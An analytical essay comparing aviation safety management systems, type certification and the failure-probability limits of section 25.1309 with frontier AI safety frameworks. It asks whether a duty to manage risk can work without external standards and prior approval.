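# Safety management systems in aviation and frontier AI: management on top of technical rules, and management without them

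## Safety management systems and frontier AI safety frameworks

A safety management system (SMS) is an organisation's formal process for finding hazards, controlling their risks, checking that the controls work, and assigning responsibility for these tasks. The law requires airlines to run one. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) extended this requirement to aircraft makers with its rule *Safety Management Systems* (2024). The requirement supplements older law. Governments already approved aircraft designs, licensed pilots and wrote detailed operating rules before they required any airline to manage its risks formally.

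Developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) now run processes that look much like aviation's safety management systems. Many have published a frontier safety framework, a document on how the developer assesses severe risks from its models and what safeguards it will apply. Frontier AI has no technical standards or design approval comparable to aviation's. Can a duty to manage risk be effective without them, or is it effective in aviation partly because aviation has them?

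Scholars disagree about how much AI regulation should rely on such a duty. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue that it should be the main tool, alongside some fixed rules, because AI is too varied and changes too fast for regulators to know which fixed rules to write. Wasil, Clymer and Krueger (2024), in *Affirmative safety*, propose that a regulator set risk thresholds and require developers of high-risk systems to present evidence that they stay below them before building or deploying those systems.

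### Three types of regulation

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, sort rules by whether they apply while a firm plans, while it acts, or when the results come out.

A prescriptive rule applies at the stage when the firm acts, and states what the firm must do or build (Coglianese and Lazer call this technology-based regulation). Runway markings are a clear example in aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, describes them in its *Safety Management Manual (SMM)* as "necessarily prescriptive", because some things have to be the same everywhere so that, for example, a pilot can read the markings at an unfamiliar airport.

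A performance-based rule sets a result and lets the firm choose how to achieve it. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a paper on certifying AI, cites ARP 4754, an aerospace guideline. Under it, engineers work out how critical each aircraft function is, then hold the system behind it to an acceptable probability of failure. A designer might meet that limit with a more reliable part or with a spare. According to ICAO's manual, the firm must give the authority data showing that its solution achieves the result, and the authority needs people who can judge the data.

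Management-based regulation intervenes at the planning stage. It requires firms to plan for, assess and control their own risks, and to keep their plans open to outside inspection. The duty to run an SMS is an example. The regulator lists the elements a plan must have, such as hazard identification, procedures for correcting problems and staff training, and the firm works out the details. Coglianese and Lazer expect this to work best where firms differ a lot and regulators have trouble monitoring results. Coglianese and Crum think AI meets both conditions.

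ICAO's manual classifies the duty to have a hazard-identification process as performance-based, since each company may design its own method. Under Coglianese and Lazer's scheme, it is management-based because it requires a process but sets no level of safety. Their scheme is the better guide for AI because, as the manual itself notes, a company may be able to show that it has a hazard reporting system, and so satisfy the letter of the regulation, without being able to show that the system works. A limit on failure probability leaves less room for this, because a design that exceeds the limit fails regardless of its paperwork.

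### One hazard in an SMS

ICAO divides an SMS into four components: safety policy and objectives, safety risk management, safety assurance, and safety promotion. An example from the FAA can be used to illustrate them. An airline's pilots start to notice that landings at one airport have become more difficult. The FAA describes the pilots' reports, the airline's assessment, and its notice to the airport. The remaining steps below are illustrative and based on ICAO's list of what each component contains.

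*Safety policy* has to be in place before the first awkward landing. By then, senior managers have signed a policy, named the executive accountable for it, appointed a safety manager and told staff how to report problems. Otherwise, each pilot may blame an awkward landing on a bad day and not report it.

*Safety risk management* starts when several reports reach management. Staff compare them, identify the hazard, and estimate how likely an accident is and how bad it would be. Then they choose a control, which might be to brief crews on the approach and lower the crosswind limit for that runway. They also notify the airport, which may be the only party able to remove the cause. The FAA's 2024 rule requires companies to give this kind of notice to other organisations that contribute to the safety of their products or services.

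*Safety assurance* means checking whether the control works. The airline monitors later landings. It goes back to the assessment if they are no easier, or if circumstances change, for instance when it sends a different type of aircraft to the same airport.

*Safety promotion* covers training and communication. Crews learn what the reports uncovered, even if they have never flown where the problems occurred, and they see that reporting had an effect.

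The FAA's other example involves more than one company. A technician on an assembly line uses a tool without knowing that it is badly calibrated. Months or years later, an airline's pilots report minor, repeated flight-control problems, and the airline passes the report to the manufacturer. The manufacturer traces the fault to the tool, corrects its calibration process, inspects tools more often, works out which delivered aircraft may have the defect, and sends maintenance instructions to every operator.

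Both hazards are local, and no rule-writer could have listed the particular runway or tool in advance. A management duty is useful in such cases. But both examples also depend on technical standards that the SMS does not supply. A tool is out of calibration only relative to a specification, and the maintenance instructions restore the aircraft to a design that an authority has already approved.

### What a frontier safety framework contains

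The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest survey of the frameworks as they stood at the start of 2026. Four parts recur across these frameworks.

A framework lists *risk domains*, which usually include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyber capabilities, and advanced autonomous behaviour by the model. For each domain, the developer sets *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which the model would become markedly more dangerous. The developer runs *evaluations* to test whether the model has reached a threshold, and commits to *safeguards* that apply if it has. This link between threshold and safeguard is an "if-then commitment". For example, if a model can meaningfully help a novice make and use a biological weapon, then the developer will tighten security, restrict deployment and monitor use in real time.

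OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in the version that Bengio and colleagues summarise, covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI requires safeguards and security controls for models at the "High" level, which could amplify existing pathways to severe harm. If a model reaches the "Critical" level, where it could open unprecedented new pathways to such harm, OpenAI commits to halting further development until its protections meet a stricter standard. Other developers differ in where they set the tiers, how often they test, and how much margin they leave between a worrying test result and the threshold.

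The commitments have had some effect. In 2025, several developers announced that a new model had triggered an early warning, or that they could not rule out that further testing would show it had crossed a threshold. They applied stronger safeguards as a precaution.

A frontier AI safety framework most closely matches the risk management and safety assurance components of an SMS. Evaluations resemble hazard identification and risk assessment, safeguards are risk controls, and monitoring after release is a form of safety assurance. Some developers have internal panels that review new systems, which is close to how an SMS assigns responsibility under safety policy. Safety promotion has no obvious counterpart in the framework.

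Airlines and AI developers also look for hazards in different ways. Pilots report whatever seems wrong to them, and the airline then works out what harm might follow. A developer starts from a short list of severe harms and tests for capabilities that could lead to them, so it may have no test for a danger outside the list. Even for the listed harms, the tests measure capability rather than risk. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) treats a capability as a source of risk and a test score as one input to a risk estimate. To estimate the likelihood and amount of harm, someone still has to ask who would use the capability, against what target and by what route.

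The analogy between safety management systems and frontier AI safety frameworks comes from commentators, who have drawn on several parts of aviation. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) traces one line of this work, from Koessler and Schuett's review of risk-assessment techniques in aviation, nuclear power and other fields to proposals for AI safety cases (structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use). CFG's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* compares AI with the building blocks of risk management in aviation and three other industries. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, look to aviation's industry consortia. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, begin with aircraft flight-control engineering. Flight-control engineers work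 towards the approval of a design, which is different from managing an airline's hazard reports. An appeal to aviation's example can therefore refer either to the technical rules or to the management on top of them.

Frontier safety frameworks lack the legal standing of an SMS. According to the National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024), the American SMS duty is tied to the stricter operating certificates that commercial carriers must hold. Frontier safety frameworks began as voluntary documents, though the European Union and California now impose risk management duties on developers through their own AI laws.

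### The baseline layer and its two properties

An airline's SMS sits on top of a *baseline layer* of requirements that are set outside the firm and bind it whatever its own risk process concludes. These include technical standards, design approval, licences and operating rules. For example, an airline's pilots would need licences even if its risk assessment concluded that they could fly safely without them.

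Fatigue rules show how far a firm's own process can change the technical rules it must follow. ICAO's standards require each state to set limits on flight time and duty time. Each state decides whether to also let airlines manage fatigue through their own risk systems, with limits different from the fixed ones, and writes the regulations for doing so. An airline without the expertise to run such a system stays with the fixed limits.

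The layer has two properties, which people debating AI often conflate. The first is an *external standard*, meaning that someone other than the firm decides what counts as safe enough. The second is a *prior showing*, meaning that the firm must demonstrate compliance to an authority before putting the product into use.

A single sentence of American aviation law combines rules set outside the firm with a requirement for official approval. The head of the FAA issues a type certificate, the approval for an aircraft design, only after finding that the aircraft "meets the regulations and minimum standards".

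Food safety law can impose an external standard without requiring a prior showing. American meat and poultry plants must analyse their hazards, pick the points in production where they can control them, and set a limit for each point. As Coglianese and Lazer describe, a plant needs no advance approval for this plan, but it breaks the law if it ships contaminated food, whatever limits it chose. Some management-based rules do require a regulator to approve the plan. Where the firm has picked its own limits, that is a prior showing without an external standard, because the regulator judges in advance a standard that it did not write.

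| | Firm must satisfy an authority before use | No showing before use |
|---|---|---|
| **Standard set outside the firm** | Type certificate for an aircraft design | Ban on shipping contaminated food |
| **Standard set by the firm** | Risk plan that needs approval, with limits of the firm's choosing | Voluntary frontier safety framework |

The SMS requirement itself involves little advance proof of compliance. Under the 2024 rule, existing commuter and on-demand operators declare their own compliance, and the FAA dropped a proposal that existing airlines submit SMS revisions for its acceptance. A regulator can more easily go without such proof when it has already approved the aircraft and certificated the operator.

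In early 2026, frontier AI was weak on both the external standard and the prior showing that a risk is acceptable. Bengio and colleagues found that company policies and practices often set the tolerated level of risk implicitly, and that their safety frameworks typically lack the explicit quantitative risk thresholds found in aviation or nuclear power. They also found no established mechanism for validating, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable.

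Proposals for filling the gap differ in whether they would supply an external standard, a requirement to satisfy an authority before release, or both. Wasil and colleagues ask for both. Touzet and colleagues sketch an option that also includes both, in which developers model their risks, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with preset thresholds when they certify a system for deployment. Coglianese and Crum allow that a regulator might have to approve a firm's management plan where the danger calls for stricter control. The firm would then have to satisfy an authority first, but with little external standard to meet. Their main objection to fixed rules is that regulators cannot know enough to write them for such a varied technology. That objection applies to an external standard, but less to letting an authority examine a developer's evidence before release.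 Without a standard of its own, however, the authority could only check whether the developer had met the standard it set for itself.

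## Design approval, licences and operating rules in aviation

Boeing applied for approval of its new 787-8 airliner on 28 March 2003, according to the FAA's *Special Conditions* (2007). The FAA issued the type certificate in August 2011, and the first passengers flew that October. By then Boeing and the FAA had resolved most of the design questions that an airline's SMS treats as settled. The 787 is a useful example of the approval process because so much of its design was new. Its structure was largely carbon fibre, it carried lithium-ion batteries, and its computer networks had connections that an intruder might exploit.

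### From application to type certificate

The process starts with a certification basis, the list of requirements a particular design must meet. For a large airliner, most of the list comes from part 25 of the American aviation regulations, which covers topics from structural strength to emergency exits. The version in force on the date of application normally applies, so the rules do not change during a project.

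Changes to an approved aircraft again raise the question of which rules apply. For a change to the 787, the FAA required Boeing to show that the altered aircraft met either the rules listed in the original certificate or those in force when Boeing applied for the change, except where the FAA agreed to earlier versions. Old requirements can continue to apply for decades this way. Boeing obtained certification for the 737 MAX in 2017 as a change to a type that dated from 1967.

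Part 25 had no adequate standard for several of the 787's features. When this happens, the FAA writes special conditions, which are requirements for one design. One set covered crashworthiness, because a carbon-fibre fuselage may not crumple in a crash the way an aluminium one does. Another covered unauthorised access to the aircraft's systems and data networks. Others covered a nitrogen system that makes the fuel tanks less flammable (FAA, 2010). For the lithium-ion batteries, nine special conditions replaced four paragraphs of the ordinary rule on electrical equipment, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2014).

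The first three of these sets each aim for a level of safety equivalent to the one that existing standards provide. The FAA therefore had to work out what would make a carbon-fibre fuselage or a networked cockpit as safe as the aircraft it had already approved, without deciding afresh how safe an airliner should be. This method needs an accepted level of safety to match, and the lack of one for frontier AI models would make it difficult to write special conditions for them in the same way.

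Sometimes a rule covers a feature, but the design does not meet it exactly. The FAA can still accept the design through an equivalent-safety finding if other features compensate and make it equally safe. For years the FAA used these findings, along with special conditions, to deal with new flight-control technology. It then revised the general rules in *System Safety Assessments* (2024) and expects to write fewer special conditions as a result. Case-by-case requirements can thus let the FAA approve novel aircraft before it updates the general rules, but updating them is slow. The last of several expert groups on these rules finished its work in May 2010, and the revision took another fourteen years.

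Once the list exists, the applicant must choose a means of compliance for each item, which is an agreed way of showing that the design meets it. For a wing, the means include a load test or an analysis supported by earlier tests. The structure must hold for three seconds under one and a half times the greatest load expected in service. For the failure of a flight computer, the applicant relies mostly on analysis, with ground, flight or simulator tests where the effects are uncertain. The FAA's advisory circulars describe methods it will accept. An applicant may propose a different method, though the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) recommends agreeing on it early.

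The applicant shows compliance, and the FAA then makes a finding of compliance, which is its own judgment that the evidence is good enough. When the findings are complete, the FAA issues the type certificate, with a data sheet that sets the conditions and limits for the design. The 787 data sheet from the UK CAA, Britain's aviation regulator, is 60 pages long (UK CAA, 2026).

Other countries can use these findings. According to the New Zealand CAA's *Type Acceptance Report* (2020), New Zealand accepted the 787 by validating the American certificate and set no special requirements for import. The report covers New Zealand's operating rules separately. Design approval dealt with whether the aircraft was sound, and each country still had to decide how airlines should fly it.

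### The limit on catastrophic failures

One rule in part 25, section 25.1309, applies to almost every system on the aircraft. Engineers take each function and ask what would happen if the aircraft lost it, or if it went wrong. They classify the result by severity, and the class determines how often the failure may happen. The FAA circular gives these classes and figures:

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Permitted likelihood | Average probability per flight hour |
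|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | Probable | About 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | Remote | About 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, or serious or fatal injury to a few people | Extremely remote | About 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | About 10⁻⁹ or less |

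A single failure must also not cause a catastrophic failure condition. Designers must assume that any one component can fail on any flight, however reliable it is, and design the aircraft to survive that failure. This idea, called fail-safe design, is older than the probability figures, and the FAA (1988) applied it in the previous version of the circular.

The figure of 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion, comes from Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. They estimated that roughly a tenth of these were caused by the aircraft's own systems, which gave one per ten million hours, or 10⁻⁷. They wanted the combined rate of all catastrophic system failures on an aircraft to stay below that.

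Adding them all up proved impractical. The regulators therefore assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The limit applies to each failure condition, so it does not mean that an airliner may crash only once in a billion hours. The FAA states that its figures are not accident-rate goals. The figure of one hundred conditions is not an actual count either, and an aircraft with 300 such conditions, each exactly at the limit, would exceed the total that the British regulators had in mind.

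The figure was derived from an approximate accident rate, a rough share and a round number, so its later record is a better argument for it. The FAA has kept the Concorde values because aircraft designed to them, using fail-safe methods and engineering judgment as well, have proved acceptably safe in service.

### Two channels and a shared cause

Suppose that a flight-control function has two channels, either of which can do the job alone, and that losing both would be catastrophic. Each channel fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, or once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the chance of both in the same hour is:

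10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰

That is a tenth of the limit, so the design passes. Now suppose that 1% of failures have a cause that disables both channels together. The rate of losing both becomes about:

0.01 × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁷

The design now exceeds the limit a hundredfold, although each channel is as reliable as before. To get back to 10⁻⁹, the designer would have to cut the shared failures from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand. Even that would not normally be enough, because the FAA counts failures that the applicant cannot show to be independent as a single failure, and a single failure must not be catastrophic.

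Engineers therefore spend much of their effort looking for causes that could make both channels fail. The channels might share a power supply or a sensor, fluid might leak onto both, or a mechanic might make the same mistake on both. Engineers examine each zone of the aircraft for equipment that could damage its neighbours, and they consider outside events such as a bird strike or a burst tyre. They also check whether an error in specification or manufacture could affect both channels.

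The calculation also assumes that somebody notices when the first channel fails. If one channel can fail silently and mechanics test it every 1,000 hours, there is about a 1% chance just before a test that it has already failed. Multiplying that by 10⁻⁵, the chance that the other channel fails in the next hour, again gives about 10⁻⁷. To meet the limit, mechanics would have to keep the chance of a hidden failure at or below one in 10,000, which here means testing the channel about every ten hours.

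According to the FAA, the rules before 2024 did not prevent it from approving an aircraft with a hidden failure that needed only one more failure to cause an accident. The revised rule requires designers to eliminate such failures as far as practical, or else minimise the time they stay hidden. Where two failures would together be catastrophic and either could stay hidden for more than one flight, the designer must show three things:

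- adding more fault tolerance is impractical;
- once one failure is present, the chance of the rest following is remote, on the order of 10⁻⁵ per hour or less;
- the combined probability of the hidden failures is no more than one in 1,000.

These limits apply in addition to the 10⁻⁹ figure. If the analysis depends on repeating a test at a certain interval, the manufacturer must list that test among the aircraft's airworthiness limitations, and the airline must carry it out.

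### Software

Two channels give little protection against a software error if both run the same program, because the same input can trigger the same error in each. Software failure rates are also hard to estimate. Service records show how quickly a pump wears out, but a program's errors are present from the start and cause failures when circumstances expose them. The FAA acknowledges that exhaustive testing of a complex system may be impossible. Demonstrating a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour by running a single machine would take more than 100,000 years.

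Aviation uses development assurance, which requires a certain rigour of development instead of a measured failure rate. The standard for software is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011 and the FAA accepts as a means of compliance. The safety assessment assigns each piece of software a level, from A, where an error could contribute to a catastrophe, to E, where an error would have no effect on safety. Level A software must meet 71 objectives, level D software 26, and level E software none.

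The objectives cover planning, written requirements, design, code, testing and control of changes. At the higher levels, developers must be able to trace each piece of code back to a requirement, which guards against unneeded code. Also at these levels, people other than the author must do some of the checking.

Testing also gets stricter with the level. For example, a line of code might sound a warning if the aircraft is low and its landing gear is up. At level C, the tests must run that line at least once. At level A, they must also show that each of the two conditions can change the outcome by itself. Tests that varied only the altitude would not reveal that a program failed to check the landing gear.

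None of this produces a probability. Regulators set a verifiable, quantitative safety limit on an aircraft function, but for the software behind it, they check how people developed it and never measure whether it meets the limit. Aviation is therefore weaker support for a numerical AI threshold than *Bounding the Black Box* suggests. The paper presents aviation as a model for AI and as proof that regulators can set verifiable, quantitative safety thresholds for highly complex systems.

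The paper also reports that no recorded commercial crash has been attributed to a failure in software developed under DO-178. That claim depends on a narrow meaning of "failure". The flight-control software involved in the 737 MAX crashes did what its specification required, but the specification was dangerous. Software standards can do much to make a program match its requirements, but someone still has to establish that the requirements are right. The FAA's guidance covers that task as part of the wider development process for the aircraft and its systems.

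### How prescriptive the rules are

Only some of these rules are prescriptive. Section 25.1309 is performance-based, and the FAA deliberately kept it that way when it revised the rule. European regulators already had a parallel rule that used the word "redundancy", but the FAA chose "fault tolerance" because "redundancy" could be read as requiring a backup.

For some evacuation equipment, the FAA does prescribe particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead of applying the failure limits. So many different events can lead to an evacuation that nobody can calculate the probability of needing a particular slide or emergency light. The FAA also considers it infeasible to quantify crew error, so the applicant has to show instead that the crew will recognise a warning and can reasonably be expected to respond in time.

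Even where a figure exists, meeting it may not be enough. If experience shows that a failure can happen, a calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ does not make the design acceptable.

Design approval always involves an external standard and a finding of compliance. The standard can require a design feature, a failure limit or a way of developing software, depending largely on what engineers can measure. An external standard for AI would therefore not have to be a failure rate, which nobody can reliably calculate for the severe harms that frontier safety frameworks cover.

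### From the factory to the airline

To build aircraft to the approved design, a manufacturer normally obtains a production certificate by showing that its factory and quality system can produce aircraft that match the design. Each aircraft then needs its own airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it conforms to the approved design and is in a condition for safe flight. In 2024, the FAA extended the SMS duty to more organisations, including manufacturers that hold both a type certificate and a production certificate for the same product.

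Both pilots of an American airliner must also hold an airline transport pilot certificate, which normally takes 1,500 hours of flying, and a type rating for the model they fly. Operating rules govern the flight itself. On a domestic route, for example, the aircraft must carry enough fuel to reach its destination, continue to an alternate airport if the flight requires one, and then fly for another 45 minutes.

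Each of these requirements closes a question that the airline might otherwise have answered for itself:

| Requirement | What it settles | What the airline can still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Type certificate | The design is acceptable within stated limits | To fly within narrower limits |
| Production certificate | The factory can build aircraft to that design | To inspect a new aircraft more closely |
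| Airworthiness certificate | This aircraft matches the design and is fit to fly | To take it out of service early |
| Pilot certificate and type rating | The minimum skill and experience of the crew | To train or test pilots further |
| Operating rules | Minimum fuel, crew and equipment, among other things | To carry more fuel or cancel a flight |
| Airworthiness directive | A known defect needs a stated remedy by a deadline | To act sooner |

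The last column contains only additions to safety. An airline can use its SMS to raise safety above the required minimum, for example by lowering the crosswind limit for a difficult runway, but it cannot go below the minimum on its own. If the airline thinks a requirement is unnecessary, it can ask for an exemption or propose an alternative, and the aviation authority decides.

Airworthiness directives are needed because design approval can be wrong. The FAA issues one when it finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist or develop in other aircraft of the same design. A directive may require an inspection, a new part or a limit on operation, and it is illegal to fly an aircraft that does not comply.

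In January 2013, soon after the Boeing 787 entered service, batteries on two of the aircraft failed nine days apart, and one caught fire on the ground in Boston. The FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive that grounded every American 787, and other countries followed. The aircraft stayed grounded for about three months, until the FAA approved a redesigned battery installation. During certification, Boeing had estimated that a battery would give off smoke less than once in ten million flight hours, but the whole fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours when the two batteries failed.

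The FAA had written special conditions for the 787's batteries and found that the batteries met them. Showing compliance in advance depends on sound analysis, which is least reliable for new technology, where it is most needed. But once the error came to light, the FAA could ground every American 787 at once, and airlines had to comply even if their own risk assessments favoured continuing to fly.

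### Delegation of findings

The FAA has never had enough engineers to make every finding of compliance itself. The law allows it to delegate, and people who work for the applicant make many of the findings. Some are individual designees. Others belong to a unit inside the company that the FAA has authorised as a whole, under an organization designation authorization. Boeing has had one since 2009.

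An engineer in such a unit might read a test report, decide whether it shows compliance with a particular paragraph of the rules, and sign the finding on the FAA's behalf. The FAA supervises the unit and can choose to make any finding itself. It would usually do so when a feature is new or an error would have severe consequences, and leave familiar matters to the company's engineers.

Delegation makes use of the company's engineers, who know the design best, and lets the FAA spend its own time on the difficult parts. But the company that pays those engineers wants the certificate soon. A regulator that delegates too much may also gradually lose the expertise it needs to supervise. Congress tightened the delegation system after the 737 MAX crashes.

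Delegation weakens the requirement to show compliance beforehand, because the person who must be satisfied may no longer be independent of the firm. But the external standard stays in place. The FAA addresses its circular to both designees and its own engineers, so they use the same severity classes and limits. If a designee accepts a catastrophic failure condition at 10⁻⁷ per hour, an FAA engineer who later reads the file can compare that figure with the limit of 10⁻⁹ and see the mistake.

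## How safety management was added to aviation's rules

The requirement to run a safety management system (SMS) is taking effect in aviation in stages. It has applied to American airlines since 2015 and will apply to charter companies with a single aircraft from 2027. The FAA kept its older rules in force when it added the SMS requirement.

### From ICAO's standard to national law

ICAO publishes its standards as annexes to the international convention on civil aviation, and member states put them into national law. According to the FAA's *Safety Management Systems for Domestic, Flag, and Supplemental Operations Certificate Holders* (2015), which is the rule for airlines, and the FAA's 2024 rule, the main steps were:

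| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 2006 | ICAO adopts a standard under which states must require an SMS from airlines |
| August 2010 | Congress orders the FAA to require one from American airlines |
| November 2013 | ICAO's Annex 19, on safety management, becomes applicable |
| January 2015 | The FAA publishes Part 5 of its regulations, which sets out the SMS duty for airlines |
| December 2020 | Congress orders the FAA to extend the duty to manufacturers |
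| December 2022 | EU rules for maintenance organisations begin to apply |
| March 2023 | EU rules for design and production organisations begin to apply |
| April 2023 | An FAA rule for larger and international airports takes effect |
| May 2024 | The FAA's rule for charter operators, air tours and manufacturers takes effect |

ICAO first wrote its SMS requirements into separate annexes for airlines and airports. Annex 19 now covers both, along with air traffic services, training organisations, and companies that design, build or maintain aircraft.

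In 2009, the FAA asked for comments on requiring an SMS from most of these groups at once: airlines, charter operators, manufacturers, repair stations and pilot schools. A year later, Congress ordered a rule for airlines, due by July 2012, and the FAA set the other groups aside to meet that date. It still published the airline rule almost two and a half years late.

Many airlines had started by then. In January 2012, 72 of about 90 were taking part in a voluntary FAA programme, and by 2018 every airline had an SMS that the FAA accepted. But Congress had already ordered a mandate by 2012, so the airlines' record is weak evidence of what companies do when no mandate is coming.

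The 2020 law, passed after the 737 MAX crashes, covered manufacturers that hold both a type certificate and a production certificate. It required them to give employees a confidential way to report hazards. Congress wanted these manufacturers to have an SMS within four years, but the FAA's rule gives existing manufacturers until May 2027. The FAA also extended its rule, on its own authority, to charter operators, air tour operators and companies that license their designs to other manufacturers.

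The European Union already required commercial airlines to have an SMS, and it set an earlier deadline of March 2025 for manufacturers to fully implement one. Its aviation regulator, EASA, warned the FAA that later American deadlines might delay the alignment of the two systems.

Access to foreign markets gave the FAA a reason to follow ICAO closely. In 2015 it declined to write a purely performance-based rule, partly because departing from ICAO's framework might have made it harder for American airlines to operate in countries that enforce it. The FAA does not require repair stations to have an SMS, but those with European approval need one under European rules. NBAA, the American business aviation association, noted in spring 2026 that the deadline for these stations had passed.

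### The 2027 deadlines

Under the 2024 rule, existing charter operators, air tour operators and manufacturers must have an SMS by 28 May 2027. The FAA's *Safety Management System (SMS)* (2026) page still listed this date for charter operators in June 2026. Charter operators that already run an SMS under the FAA's voluntary programme have until the same date to bring it up to the new requirements.

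*Not Just a Date on the Calendar*, a September 2026 Flight Safety Foundation opinion article by the pilot and auditor Raul Bonadia Rodrigues, put the number of charter operators at roughly 1,848 and the number of air tour companies at several hundred. Most of the charter operators fly only one or two aircraft. In October 2023, only 45 charter operators were in the FAA's voluntary programme.

Reports on their progress differ. In January 2026, NBAA's *Operators Share Updates on Expanded SMS Mandate* described implementation as "well underway". But an industry survey covered in AVweb's *VAI Survey Highlights Gaps In Readiness For 2027 SMS Mandate* found that more than a quarter of responding operators, who fly helicopters and other vertical-lift aircraft, were unprepared or had only started. According to Business Jet Traveler's *The Safety Question Worth Asking Before Your Next Charter* (2026),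 most operators had not yet said by August that they would comply. They do not have to declare compliance until the deadline, however, so some of them may already have a working SMS.

Small operators told the FAA that Part 5 suited large airlines but made little sense for small operators. A pilot who works alone, for example, would have to set up a confidential system for reporting hazards to himself. The FAA partly agreed and waived 13 provisions for operators in which one pilot does everything, from flight planning to refuelling, but it still required them to identify hazards and control the risks.

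Rodrigues worries that small companies will write the documents, declare compliance and stop there. He considers safety assurance the hardest part of an SMS. Suppose an operator finds that its crews continue with unstable landing approaches, and sends them a reminder. To learn whether the reminder worked, the operator has to compare flight data, pilot reports and flight observations. A company with two aircraft rarely employs anyone with that as their main job.

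### What the FAA wrote about compliance with other rules

The FAA wrote in a footnote to its 2024 rule that an SMS "does not excuse noncompliance with existing regulations." In 2015, it had likewise written that it did not intend "to alter the existing regulatory standards" or the approvals that airlines already needed.

Part 5 requires an airline to control the risks that it judges unacceptable in its own analysis. Several trade groups feared that the FAA would use this duty to impose new requirements without the public consultation that rulemaking involves. The FAA answered that airlines already had similar duties. For example, an airline's manual must contain procedures for hazardous weather, but no regulation lists every type of weather that counts as hazardous. The airline has to work out which conditions affect its routes, write procedures for them and follow them.

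An SMS may lead an airline to tighten such a procedure, and the new version then binds that airline. If the FAA decides that every airline needs it, the FAA must consult the public and make a rule. A hazard that one company finds can thus lead to a new baseline rule for the whole industry.

Others asked what level of safety an airline's SMS had to achieve. The US Small Business Administration wanted the FAA to look for gaps in its regulations and fill them with uniform standards. The FAA did not adopt this suggestion. It told airlines to measure their safety performance with the existing regulatory minimums "as the baseline".

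This answer is clear for hazards that the regulations cover, but the FAA also expects companies to use an SMS for risks that no regulation addresses. The airline itself decides whether those risks are acceptable, so part of aviation's safety management also lacks an external standard. That part covers only the risk that remains after aircraft approval, crew licensing and the operating rules have reduced it. Developers of frontier AI have no comparable requirements to reduce the risk first, so much more depends on the company's own judgment.

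### What an SMS adds

Regulators can only write rules for hazards they have thought of. The FAA's 2015 examples include an airline whose staff report that the procedure for loading data into a flight computer is confusing. Even if the computer meets every design standard and the crew hold the right licences, a pilot could still enter the wrong figures. Through its SMS, the airline might discover this and change the procedure or the training.

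An SMS can also help when a company breaks an existing rule by accident. In another of the FAA's examples, an airline's tracking program fails to flag inspections required by regulation, so mechanics miss some or do them late. The airline discovers the pattern through internal audits and then looks for the fault in the program.

Many hazards also involve more than one company. The FAA illustrates its 2024 requirement for hazard notices with the example of an air ambulance helicopter that nearly hits the ground. The operator finds that the terrain warnings vary in volume and are sometimes barely audible. It finds no damage to the wiring, so it suspects the design or manufacture of the warning unit. The helicopter's manufacturer explains that a previous owner had the unit added. The operator then identifies the company that makes the unit and holds the approval for the modification, and sends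 it a notice.

The FAA chose this example to show that the duty is manageable, but it also shows two gaps. The operator does not have to warn other companies that fly with the same unit, because they contribute nothing to the safety of its own flights. The maker of the warning unit might also have no duty under Part 5 to investigate a notice it receives, because holding the approval for a modification does not by itself bring a company under Part 5. Older rules on reporting defects still apply.

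Another reason to have an SMS is that an airline's operations change after they are approved. The airline must assess risks again whenever it introduces or revises a system, which includes opening a route, adding a type of aircraft, hiring a different contractor or replacing its flight-planning software. Each change might comply with the rules and still create a hazard in combination with something else.

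A design can also rest on a false assumption about how people will use it. In the 2020 law, Congress required a way for airlines and pilots to send feedback to manufacturers, so that manufacturers could check whether their certification assumptions still held. The FAA regards hazard notices as the way to send this feedback. Type certification cannot provide it because certification takes place before the aircraft enters service.

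### The miscalibrated tool, step by step

In the FAA's example of the badly calibrated factory tool, the SMS and the older rules each contribute something at almost every step:

| Step | What the SMS contributes | Where the standard comes from |
|---|---|---|
| A technician assembles aircraft with the faulty tool | Nothing yet, because nobody has noticed | The tool's specification, within a production system that must build aircraft to the approved design |
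| Pilots report small, repeated flight-control problems | A way to collect reports that each seem minor | The approved design, which determines how the controls should behave |
| The airline notifies the manufacturer | A duty to pass the hazard on | Separate rules that require reports of certain failures and defects |
| The manufacturer traces the problem to the tool | An investigation that connects the cockpit with the factory | The design data, with which engineers can compare the assembled parts |
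| The manufacturer corrects the calibration and inspects tools more often | A new control, and checks that it works | The production certificate, which depends on building to the approved design |
| Airlines repair the aircraft | A list of the aircraft that may be affected, with instructions | The airworthiness certificate, which requires each aircraft to match its approved design |

Without the SMS, the aircraft would still fail to match their design, but the pilots might never report the small problems and the manufacturer might never hear of them. If the manufacturer had the reports but no approved design, it would have to decide for itself how far the controls could depart from normal before the aircraft needed repair. It would be deciding this about aircraft it had already sold and would have to pay to fix.

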